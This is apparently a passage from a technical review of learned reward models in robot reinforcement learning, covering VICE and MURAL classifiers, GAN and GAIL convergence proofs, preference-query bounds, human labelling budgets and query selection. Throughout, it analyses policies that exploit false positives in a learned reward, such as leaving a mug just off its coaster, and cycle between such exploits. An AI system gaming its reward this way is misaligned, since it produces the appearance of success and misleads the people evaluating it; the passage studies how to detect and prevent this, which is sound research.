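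If the classifier keeps its old negatives, then after two rounds half of them show B and half show C. Each exploit then scores 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, and the policy's best option is A.

What happens next depends on the labels for successful attempts. Suppose the robot succeeds every time from round 3 on, and the loop adds all these successes to the negatives.

| Rounds completed | Score at A | Score at B and at C |
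|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 9% |
| 3 | 73% | 13% |
| 10 | 53% | 33% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |

After one more round at A, the exploits score 51% and A just under 50%, so the policy returns to an exploit. From then on, it spends about one round in twenty at B and one in twenty at C. The latest policy keeps switching, but the average over all rounds settles at 90% A, 5% B and 5% C. The positives have the same shares, so this average is the end point that Fu and colleagues derive.

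The reward is nearly useless by then, because all three states score about the same. VICE's formula for *D* doesn't prevent this. It leaves out how often the policy visits each state, so the score *f* has to account for that frequency and flattens too. This may be one reason reward models learned alongside one policy can fail to train another, as McKinney and colleagues found.

If a person removes the successes from the negatives, B and C stay at 9%, A stays at 100%, and the loop settles on A with a correct reward.

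With more exploits, the loop takes longer to reach A. Suppose 100 exploits share the 10% of the positives' density that B and C had. If each refit lowers the score of only the exploit that the policy has just used, the policy needs 100 rounds before it tries A. If each refit also lowers the scores of nine similar exploits, the policy needs ten rounds. Some generalisation is essential with camera images, since moving a mug one millimetre changes the image. Too much generalisation is harmful, though, because A is only a few centimetres from B, and negatives at B could lower A's score before the robot has reached A.

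### When the classifier gives no direction

The robot in this example could already reach A half the time. If it had never reached A, ruling out the exploits would have left it with nothing to guide it there.

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a simple maze. The policy starts in the top left corner, and all the success examples are in the bottom right. A classifier trained to convergence draws a sharp boundary somewhere between them and scores every place the policy has visited close to zero. Mixup addresses this problem.

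Common regularisation methods, such as stopping the classifier's training early or keeping its weights small, make the boundary smoother. But the smoother reward can rise as the straight-line distance to the goal shrinks, regardless of any walls in between. The policy moves closer, reaches a wall and stays there, because going around would first lower its reward. Unlike the exploits above, this false optimum needn't score as high as success, only higher than everything nearby. VICE got stuck this way, even though Li and colleagues tuned its mixup and weight penalty for the task.

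Their remedy is conditional normalised maximum likelihood, a way of making a classifier less certain about unfamiliar inputs. To score a state *s*:

1. Add *s* to the training data with the label "success", train the classifier to convergence, and record its probability of success at *s*, called *p*₁.
2. Add *s* with the label "failure" instead, train again, and record the probability of failure at *s*, called *p*₀.
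3. Set the reward to *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₀).

If nothing in the data resembles *s*, the classifier can easily fit either label, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reward is about 50%. If the data already contains many failures like *s*, a single "success" label hardly changes the classifier, so *p*₁ stays small and the reward is close to zero.

The link to visit counts is exact when the classifier treats every state separately. Suppose *s* appears *G* times among the success examples and the policy has visited it *N* times. Adding one success gives *p*₁ = (*G* + 1)/(*N* + *G* + 1), and adding one failure gives *p*₀ = (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *G* + 1). The reward is therefore

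(*G* + 1) / (*N* + *G* + 2).

For a state outside the success examples, this is 1/(*N* + 2). It starts at 50% and falls to 10% after eight visits and 1% after 98. The policy therefore earns more for going somewhere new. Since the method keeps its old negatives, an exploit the policy has abandoned doesn't regain its score, at least as long as the classifier trains on all the negatives. Successes still lose value. A state with 150 success examples scores 99% before the first visit and 50% after 150 visits.

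It helps that a neural network tends to give similar states similar scores. States near the goal tend to resemble the success examples, so their scores fall more slowly and the reward rises towards the goal. In a simulated ball-lifting task, the reward increased towards the target height even though the robot had never lifted the ball that high.

Retraining a classifier twice for every state is far too slow. For the door-opening task, Li and colleagues estimate that scoring one round of 1,000 samples and training on them would take almost six hours, compared with 20 seconds for an ordinary classifier. MURAL instead uses meta-learning to find starting weights from which a single training step approximates full retraining. This cuts the time to 39 seconds.

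MURAL outperformed VICE on all seven tasks tested: two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot hand. Each task had 150 success examples and five training runs. Adding a bonus for unfamiliar states to VICE didn't close the gap, so MURAL's advantage isn't only that it explores more. MURAL also solved a maze in most runs when the coordinates were scrambled so that neighbouring places no longer looked similar.

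All these classifiers received positions and joint angles, not images. The results strongly support the claim that a classifier can separate its data too well, but they don't show whether the fix works on camera images. Two images of the same mug under different lighting could both count as unfamiliar, and the policy would then earn a reward for changing the shadows.

### Small updates can go in circles

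The policy in the mug example trains to completion between refits. Real loops take smaller steps, and the entropy bonus spreads the policy's visits. If the policy divided its time equally between B and C, the next refit would lower both scores to 9%, even without old negatives, and the policy could then move on to A. Smaller steps may thus stop the alternation.

The loop doesn't always settle on a correct reward. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies one of the smallest possible adversarial loops. The real data is a single point at 0, the generator produces a single point at θ, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope ψ. In the mug task, θ could be the mug's distance from the centre of the coaster, and ψ could be how strongly the reward favours one direction over the other. The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0.

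Suppose the mug is too far to the right. The discriminator tilts to favour the left, and the mug moves left. But the slope keeps getting steeper until the mug arrives, so the mug slides past the centre, and the slope has to reverse. With infinitely small steps,

θ² + ψ² = constant,

so the pair goes round in a circle and never gets closer to the centre. If both players update at the same time, the circle widens. When the learning rate times the slope of the loss is 0.1, it grows by about 0.5% per step near the equilibrium, which adds up to 64% over 100 steps. With alternating updates, Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that a newer loss also goes in circles on this problem.

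Adding noise to the data makes the loop in the example converge, and so does penalising the discriminator for any slope at the real data. This penalty damps the oscillation, as friction does for a pendulum. A related penalty that pushes the slope towards 1 instead of 0 does not make the loop converge. But Hu and colleagues trained their robot hand successfully with that kind of penalty, so a method that fails on the toy problem may still work on a robot.

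For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with the zero-slope penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps. They assume that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. The first assumption fails for the robot because its rollouts include images of the mug on the way to its destination. The proof also assumes that the generator receives the discriminator's slope directly, whereas a robot's policy must learn by trial and error which actions raise the score.

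### What the convergence proofs assume

Stronger results exist for adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves that alternating updates reach the right solution for linear quadratic regulators. These are control problems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. Contact with objects breaks the linearity assumption, since a mug doesn't move until the gripper touches it.

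*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) extends the guarantee to neural networks. But Guan, Xu and Liang (2020) point out in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* that the proof needs extremely wide networks and an environment with a linear structure, and the remaining error depends on what the networks can represent.

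Guan and colleagues do not assume a linear structure. Their proof covers any environment with a finite number of states and actions, provided the policy's visits settle into a stable long-run pattern. The reward model must be trained to a set accuracy before every policy step. For a given policy, the training objective must also be strongly concave in the reward model's weights, meaning it has a single, clearly curved peak. A suitable penalty on the weights ensures this for simple reward models. The objective for a deep network usually has many peaks, and a penalty strong enough to remove them would probably stop the network from learning much. Depending on the algorithm, halving the error takes between 4 and 16 times as many samples.

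The fastest rates come from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*. With *K* attempts by the policy and *N* expert demonstrations, their error shrinks in proportion to

1/*K* + 1/*N*,

apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling both roughly halves it. The error in question includes penalties on the reward and the policy, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the same rate doesn't follow once the penalties are gone.

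Their guarantee also applies to a mixture of all the policies from the run, with one drawn at random before each attempt, and not to the last policy. This matters in the mug example, where the average over all rounds was stable but the latest policy kept switching. A robot that used the average would still go for an exploit in a tenth of its attempts.

The proof requires the set of possible reward functions to be convex, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't meet this condition, because a network that outputs the average of two others usually has to be larger. The proof also assumes that the policy's value estimates come from a set containing the exact result of every one-step look-ahead calculation, and that the policy receives bonuses for exploring uncertain actions. Part of the bound on the number of attempts grows with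 the fifth power of the rollout length, so rollouts twice as long could need 32 times as many attempts.

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) prove in *C-GAIL* that GAIL with an entropy bonus can't settle on the expert's behaviour, even with unlimited data. Suppose the expert chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10%. When the policy copies this exactly, the discriminator scores both actions at 50%. The entropy bonus still gives the rarer action a higher reward, so the policy drifts towards an even split. A small bonus would presumably move the end point only slightly. The result doesn't carry over directly to VICE's ideal formula, which allows for the bonus, but it does apply to simpler loops that combine a plain discriminator with an entropy bonus.

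Luo, Pearce and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pulls the discriminator's output towards 50%. With this term, GAIL learned faster and its performance oscillated less on five simulated control tasks. They prove stability only for a simplified version with one-step rollouts, and only when training starts close to the solution.

The proofs show that alternating updates can work under favourable conditions. None of them covers a deep network that scores camera images while a robot learns, so a team can't rely on them to decide when its own loop has settled.

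### Bounds for preference queries

Preference queries avoid part of the problem because old answers stay valid as the policy improves. The main theoretical question is then whether the policy produces the comparisons the reward model needs.

Researchers often measure this by cumulative regret, the total regret over all attempts during training. If this total grows more slowly than the number of attempts, the average regret per attempt shrinks towards zero.

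*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds on methods with guarantees of this kind. Posterior sampling keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the world, draws a model from it and acts on that model. The preference version compares behaviour based on different draws. The draws differ widely while data is scarce, so the learner explores, and they become more alike as answers accumulate.

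Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that some early analyses of preference-based reinforcement learning cover problems with finitely many states, and that other work extends to large state spaces. They credit Zhan and colleagues, among others, with later methods based on reward-free learning, in which the learner explores before it has a reward, much as PEBBLE does in its first stage.

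Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee for language models that learn from comparisons in rounds. In each round, one policy does its best according to the answers so far, and a second policy produces the responses whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. The number of rounds depends on a complexity measure *d*, which reflects how often new comparisons can still surprise a model that fits all the earlier ones. For *T* rounds, the required number of comparisons per round is

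18 *T* log(2*T*|*P*|/δ) / ε²,

where |*P*| is the number of candidate preference functions, ε the allowed error and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. *T* has to be at least 2*d*.

If *d* = 10, 20 rounds are enough. With a million candidates, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 740,000 comparisons per round, or nearly 15 million in total. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The bound covers the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how many comparisons a real task needs.

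The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidates is the true preference function. A visual reward model breaks this assumption if it scores single images while people judge how gently the robot moves. Even when the assumption holds, people may be mistaken, as in the gripper case. The language-model setting is also simpler than a robot's, because the model gives one response to each prompt and doesn't have to reach a state before anyone can judge that state.

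### Variation between runs and when to stop

In practice, researchers judge convergence from a handful of training runs, and these can differ a lot. On VICE's Ant task with the ANY query, the spread across five runs was 0.55, nearly as large as the average final distance of 0.62. The refitted reward may not be the cause, since policies trained on the true outcome, a reward that never changes, had an even larger spread of 1.55.

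Averaging over runs can also hide a loop that keeps cycling instead of settling. If two runs alternate between success and failure in opposite rounds, their average success rate is 50% in every round. Plotting each run separately, as Fu and colleagues do in an appendix, avoids this. Mescheder and colleagues note that, for image generators, no measure reliably detects a failure to converge when the data has many dimensions.

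Even a true measure of progress can be misleading. In experiments by Li and colleagues, several methods kept getting closer to the goal by the researchers' distance measures, but their success rates showed that they were often stuck.

Researchers often fix the length of training in advance. Fu and colleagues used 1,000 iterations for the walking and pushing tasks and 150 for the maze. If the loop is cycling, a fixed limit may end training while the policy is using an exploit.

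Ye and colleagues prove only that some round produces a good policy, so their algorithm saves the policies from all rounds and picks the best one on a validation set. A robotics team could do the same by saving the policy at intervals and having a person judge a few test rollouts of each. It should then test the winner again, because its score may be partly luck. If ten policies each succeed 60% of the time and each gets ten test rollouts, there is a 38% chance that at least one succeeds nine or more times.

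The team could also keep some rollouts of every exploit it has found and rescore them after each refit. In the first version of the mug example, B's score would jump from 5% back to 100% after the second refit, and the team would see the cycle before the robot returned to B.

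## How much human labelling the loop needs

Published label budgets for a single simulated robot task range from ten comparisons to 50,000. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ten, all of stored recordings. Lee and colleagues used up to 50,000 when they tested PEBBLE on opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. A program with access to the true reward made all of these comparisons, so neither figure measures human work.

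The table below shows who answered the queries in the main studies. Times marked "est." assume three to five seconds per answer, the average pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

| Method | Labels per task | Who gave them | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE, Fu and colleagues | 500 to 10,000 success examples | Simulator states, collected beforehand | No queries |
| VICE-RAQ, Singh and colleagues | 80 success images, then 25 to 75 yes-or-no answers | A person | 1 to 6 minutes (est.) |
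| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 comparisons | Mostly contractors | 35 to 60 minutes (est.) |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 comparisons | Contractors | Up to 5 hours |
| Christiano and colleagues, new behaviours | 800 to 1,300 comparisons | The researchers | About an hour |
| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues, locomotion | 400 to 1,400 comparisons | Program with the true reward | 20 minutes to 2 hours for a person (est.) |
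| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues, manipulation | 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons | Program with the true reward | 2 to 69 hours for a person (est.) |
| PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues, human experiments | 50 to 200 comparisons | The researchers | At most an hour |
| Torne and colleagues, physical robot | 239 to 325 pairs of videos, with several judgments on each | Annotators | Not estimated |
| RLER, Wu and colleagues, physical robot | 100 outcome labels | Not stated | Not estimated |
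| SPEAR, Wu and colleagues, physical robot | 500 to 720 comparisons | Vision-language model | None |
| OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues, manipulation | 10 comparisons | Program with the true reward | Under a minute for a person (est.) |
| OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues, Atari | 50 comparisons per participant | 15 recruited people | 3 to 4 minutes each (est.) |

PEBBLE's small human labelling budgets come from experiments in which the researchers' own answers taught simulated robots how to move. Its manipulation results come from separate experiments. The one-hour limit is loose, since it allows up to 18 seconds for each of 200 answers.

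The number of success examples VICE needs is also uncertain. Singh and colleagues say it usually takes around 50,000 to learn a task from images, whereas Fu and colleagues used 1,000 and 10,000 on their two camera tasks.

Human answers can already be cheap when training is simulated. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. This estimate doesn't carry over to a physical robot, which needs a person for more than answering questions.

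### Work that a query count leaves out

In the mug task, VICE-RAQ used 25 human queries in about 90 minutes, or one every 3.6 minutes. Queries covered 0.4% of the robot's time steps in this task, about 0.2% in the cloth task and about 0.4% in the book task. Answering all 25 probably took a minute or two, but someone had to be available for the whole session.

Collecting the 80 success images also takes work. In the book task, the images had to show the book in each of the open slots so that the classifier would accept either one. By comparison, HIL-SERL's operator gathers about 1,200 labelled images in five minutes. That is more than ten times as many labels as VICE-RAQ needed for the mug, but collecting them may take less of a person's time. The operator has more work to do later, watching the policy train and correcting it.

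Resetting the scene can take as much human time as labelling, or more. In the SPEAR experiments on a physical robot, a vision-language model answered 20 questions after every ten attempts, so 720 answers cover 360 attempts at opening the drawer. A person put the objects back after each attempt. At ten seconds per reset, this took an hour of work, spread over about five hours of robot movement. Answering the 720 questions would have taken a person 36 to 60 minutes. Automating the answers therefore removed perhaps half of the hands-on work but did not reduce the time spent waiting for the robot.

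When a person has to reset the task between attempts, halving the number of attempts may save more human time than halving the number of questions. Labels that take little human time would help much more if the robot could reset the task itself.

### Whether the savings survive real people

A scripted teacher never gets tired or presses the wrong key. To find out how much this matters, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated teachers with one human weakness each:

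- **Noisy.** The teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs mostly on close pairs. If the true totals differ by 1, it picks the worse clip 27% of the time. If they differ by 5, it does so less than 1% of the time.
- **Mistaken.** The teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- **Skipping.** The teacher declines to answer when neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.
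- **Tying.** The teacher calls two clips equal when their true totals are close.
- **Short-sighted.** Each step counts only 90% as much as the step after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last 20 then carry 88% of the weight.

The tests covered two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, with ten training runs per condition. PEBBLE and a reimplementation of the 2017 method both did fairly well with the skipping and tying teachers, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. Lee and colleagues don't discuss the short-sighted teacher's results separately.

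Letting the teacher skip queries or declare ties even worked better than perfect answers on the four-legged robot. When a teacher must choose between two nearly equal clips, the reward model may fit that minor distinction at the expense of more useful ones. An interface for human teachers should therefore include buttons for "equal" and "can't tell", as Christiano's did.

Wrong answers shouldn't be very expensive in principle. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries

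1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.53 bits,

compared with 1 bit for a perfect answer, so an ideal learner would need about 1.9 times as many. Neural reward models evidently fall short of this ideal. They can memorise a wrong answer, and an answer that contradicts a confident prediction changes the weights more than one that agrees with it. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards a less extreme target than 0 or 1, but it didn't help. Their reward models received joint angles and positions, so the tests don't cover mistakes that arise because a camera image is ambiguous.

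Experiments with real people have gone better than the mistaken teacher would suggest. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers were between half as efficient and equally efficient as scripted ones, except on the four-legged task, where human answers did better. In Atari games, 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. On Q\*bert, however, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, by contrast, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the policy beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

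Contractors also answered at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the policy's behaviour. On the one-legged robot, progress was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the usual schedule. This problem does not arise in experiments with a scripted teacher, which answers immediately.

Yang and colleagues tested *OPRIDE* on five Atari games, using a reward learned from images and comparisons made by 15 people with gaming experience. Each person made 50 comparisons per game. If the researchers pooled the answers, each game took 750 comparisons, far fewer than the 5,500 used in 2017, although *OPRIDE* learns from stored recordings instead of training a policy from scratch. It scored higher than four other methods on every game, including 257 on Breakout against 154 for the next best. The method works with real human answers, but the experiment included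 no scripted teacher, so it doesn't measure how many extra labels human error makes necessary.

Smaller studies suggest the same thing. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, ratings from eight people worked only slightly worse than simulated ratings. Torne and colleagues' annotators judged videos of a physical robot, where no program could compute the true reward, so nobody could measure how much harm their mistakes did.

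The number of labels needed with a scripted teacher is best treated as a lower bound on the number needed from people. Doubling it is a reasonable first guess if the labellers are attentive and can see the task clearly. For a task like Q\*bert, where people misread the clips, even many times more labels may not be enough.

### Whether choosing questions well saves labels

A human's answer to a query can reduce uncertainty in the reward model without helping the policy improve. Suppose a robot arm is learning to grip a mug, and the reward models' predictions differ most on a clip from the first hour of training, when the arm was knocking the mug off the table. Labelling that clip would resolve the difference, but the arm no longer makes that mistake, so the label would not improve its policy.

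Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a task where a point must cross a square to reach a goal. They ran PEBBLE with random queries and with disagreement queries, and both kinds were often about places the current policy no longer visited. When they asked only about recent behaviour, the policy learned noticeably faster.

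They pick pairs of clips at random from the most recent rollouts, usually the last ten. This makes a large difference once the replay buffer is full. If the buffer holds 100 rollouts of equal length, two clips drawn at random from all of it both come from the last ten only 1% of the time.

The full method, QPA, makes two further changes. It also draws half of the policy's training experience from recent rollouts, so the policy learns most where the reward model has recent labels. It then cuts each labelled pair of clips into many shorter pairs with the same label. With a scripted teacher and five runs per task, QPA clearly beat PEBBLE and SURF on all six locomotion tasks and used labels more efficiently on three manipulation tasks.

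Part of that lead comes from the extra changes. In an ablation, recent queries helped on their own, but Hu and colleagues found that combining them with recent experience was essential to the method's success. In a more direct test of the query rule, 20% or 50% of the queries came from the whole buffer instead. Performance on locomotion tasks fell, although these queries were meant to help the policy discover better behaviour.

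Focusing on current behaviour may reduce the total number of labels, but it may also require someone to keep answering queries until training ends. A reward model that is accurate mainly around the current policy needs new answers whenever the policy's behaviour changes. On some tasks, QPA initially learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward, then stopped improving once the answers ended.

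Old clips can't be the whole reason that disagreement queries disappoint. Christiano and colleagues found that these queries sometimes hurt even with on-policy training, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge doesn't suffer from the mismatch. Reward models may also disagree about pairs that are hard to judge. But in the *B-Pref* experiments, disagreement and entropy queries beat random ones on the four-legged robot, even though they drew on all stored experience and produced more ties. Choosing clips to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible was no better than choosing at random in those experiments.

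Changing the timing of the questions has made less difference. Lee and colleagues compared an even schedule with schedules that started with twice or half as many questions per session, and found no large gain from either in most tasks. All three schedules spread the questions over training, whereas in the Atari ablation every question came at the start.

The best query rule probably depends on which error a team needs to find. Disagreement queries should work well early in training, when reward models fitted to few answers still differ and the policy could still develop in many directions. Recent queries should work best when the policy changes quickly and the buffer is long. The highest-score rule of Singh and colleagues should work best when the main danger is a false positive that the classifier scores with high confidence, because the reward models may all score it similarly, and disagreement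 queries would then miss it. That rule selects only from images recorded since the last query, so it already excludes old behaviour.

Recent comparisons have a weakness when exploitation is nearly complete. Suppose 60% of recent rollouts end with the mug just in front of the coaster and the rest end differently. A random pair then contrasts the exploit with something else

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

of the time. Once the exploit makes up 98% of rollouts, only 4% of pairs do so, and the person mostly compares one false positive with another. A yes-or-no question still works there, because the person can say that the mug isn't on the coaster without seeing an alternative. A comparison with a stored success image would also work. The experiments on QPA give no reason to expect trouble from that, since they tested random old clips and not known successes.

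### Reusing stored recordings

Offline methods select questions about existing recordings and train the policy on the same recordings, so nobody has to wait for the robot between questions.

*OPRIDE* addresses a problem similar to the one in QPA. Suppose a robot has two ways of reaching a dead end and the reward models disagree about which is better. A disagreement query might ask about those two, but a good policy would use neither. Yang and colleagues therefore train a value function for each reward model, which estimates the total future reward, and choose the pair of clips that maximises

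|(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|,

where V₁ and V₂ are two value functions and A and B are the clips. If V₁ gives A 8 and B 3, while V₂ gives A 4 and B 6, the result is |4 − (−3)| = 7. The two functions disagree about which clip is better, so the answer will count against one of them. If V₂ instead gives A 4 and B −1, both functions put A ahead by 5, the result is 0, and the question would be wasted.

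In simulation, with ten answers per task, this rule averaged 83 across seven manipulation tasks, compared with 58 for random queries and 57 for disagreement queries, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. All three versions gave less weight to distant rewards where the value estimates varied most, to limit the damage from errors in the learned reward.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that choosing queries by ensemble disagreement worked better than the alternatives they tried. The two results may be compatible, because *OPRIDE* introduced a rule that the earlier comparison didn't include. Also, with only ten answers, the reward models' predictions probably differ on almost every possible query, so disagreement is a poor way to choose among them.

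The count of ten answers also leaves out earlier human work. Each task came with 1,000 recordings, all derived from a policy that someone had scripted to solve it. Fifty followed the script with some noise added, and the other 950 replaced most of its actions with random ones. The number of answers needed varied too. On a hammering task, the score was 50 after 10 answers, 76 after 20 and 80 after 100.

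Shin and colleagues found that on many offline benchmarks, replacing every reward with zero gave policies as good as the true reward did, because the result depended mainly on the quality of the recordings. On such a benchmark, a method could appear to need almost no labels when the labels had no effect. Yang and colleagues checked for this by comparing *OPRIDE* with zero rewards. On a sweeping task, zero rewards scored 29 and *OPRIDE* scored 79, so the ten answers clearly mattered. On a pushing task, zero rewards scored 58 and *OPRIDE* scored 59, so the answers made little difference.

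Stored recordings also can't reveal a false positive that would emerge only during later optimisation. They could mean fewer questions at the start, but a person would still have to answer some about the policy's own rollouts.

### Letting a model answer

A vision-language model can answer thousands of questions, but its accuracy depends heavily on the question. In the SPEAR tests, such models rarely erred on clearly different frames. On nearly identical frames, they declined to answer 76% of the questions and got only 61.5% of the rest right.

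The formula used above for human mistakes gives about 0.04 bits for an answer that is right 61.5% of the time. Matching one perfect answer would take at least 26 such answers, or about 108 questions including the declined ones. This might still be worthwhile if computing power were plentiful and the errors were independent.

A model that answers queries in place of a human often makes systematic errors. If it mistakes a nut in the gripper for a completed assembly, as the models tested by Gumbsch and colleagues often did, it is likely to repeat the mistake when asked to label 100 similar images. Refitting on those labels would then make the reward model accept the exploit more confidently. The risk is greatest when the two models come from similar training data, because both may overlook the same details. SURF is the extreme case because the reward model supplies some of its own labels, so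 those labels reflect its own errors.

People can check the answers where errors would do the most harm. Suppose a fifth of the rollouts that the reward model scores highest are failures that the vision-language model has accepted. If a person inspects ten of these high-scoring rollouts at random, the chance of finding at least one such failure is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

The person should look at the objects themselves or use a second camera, to avoid repeating the evaluators' mistake in the gripper case.
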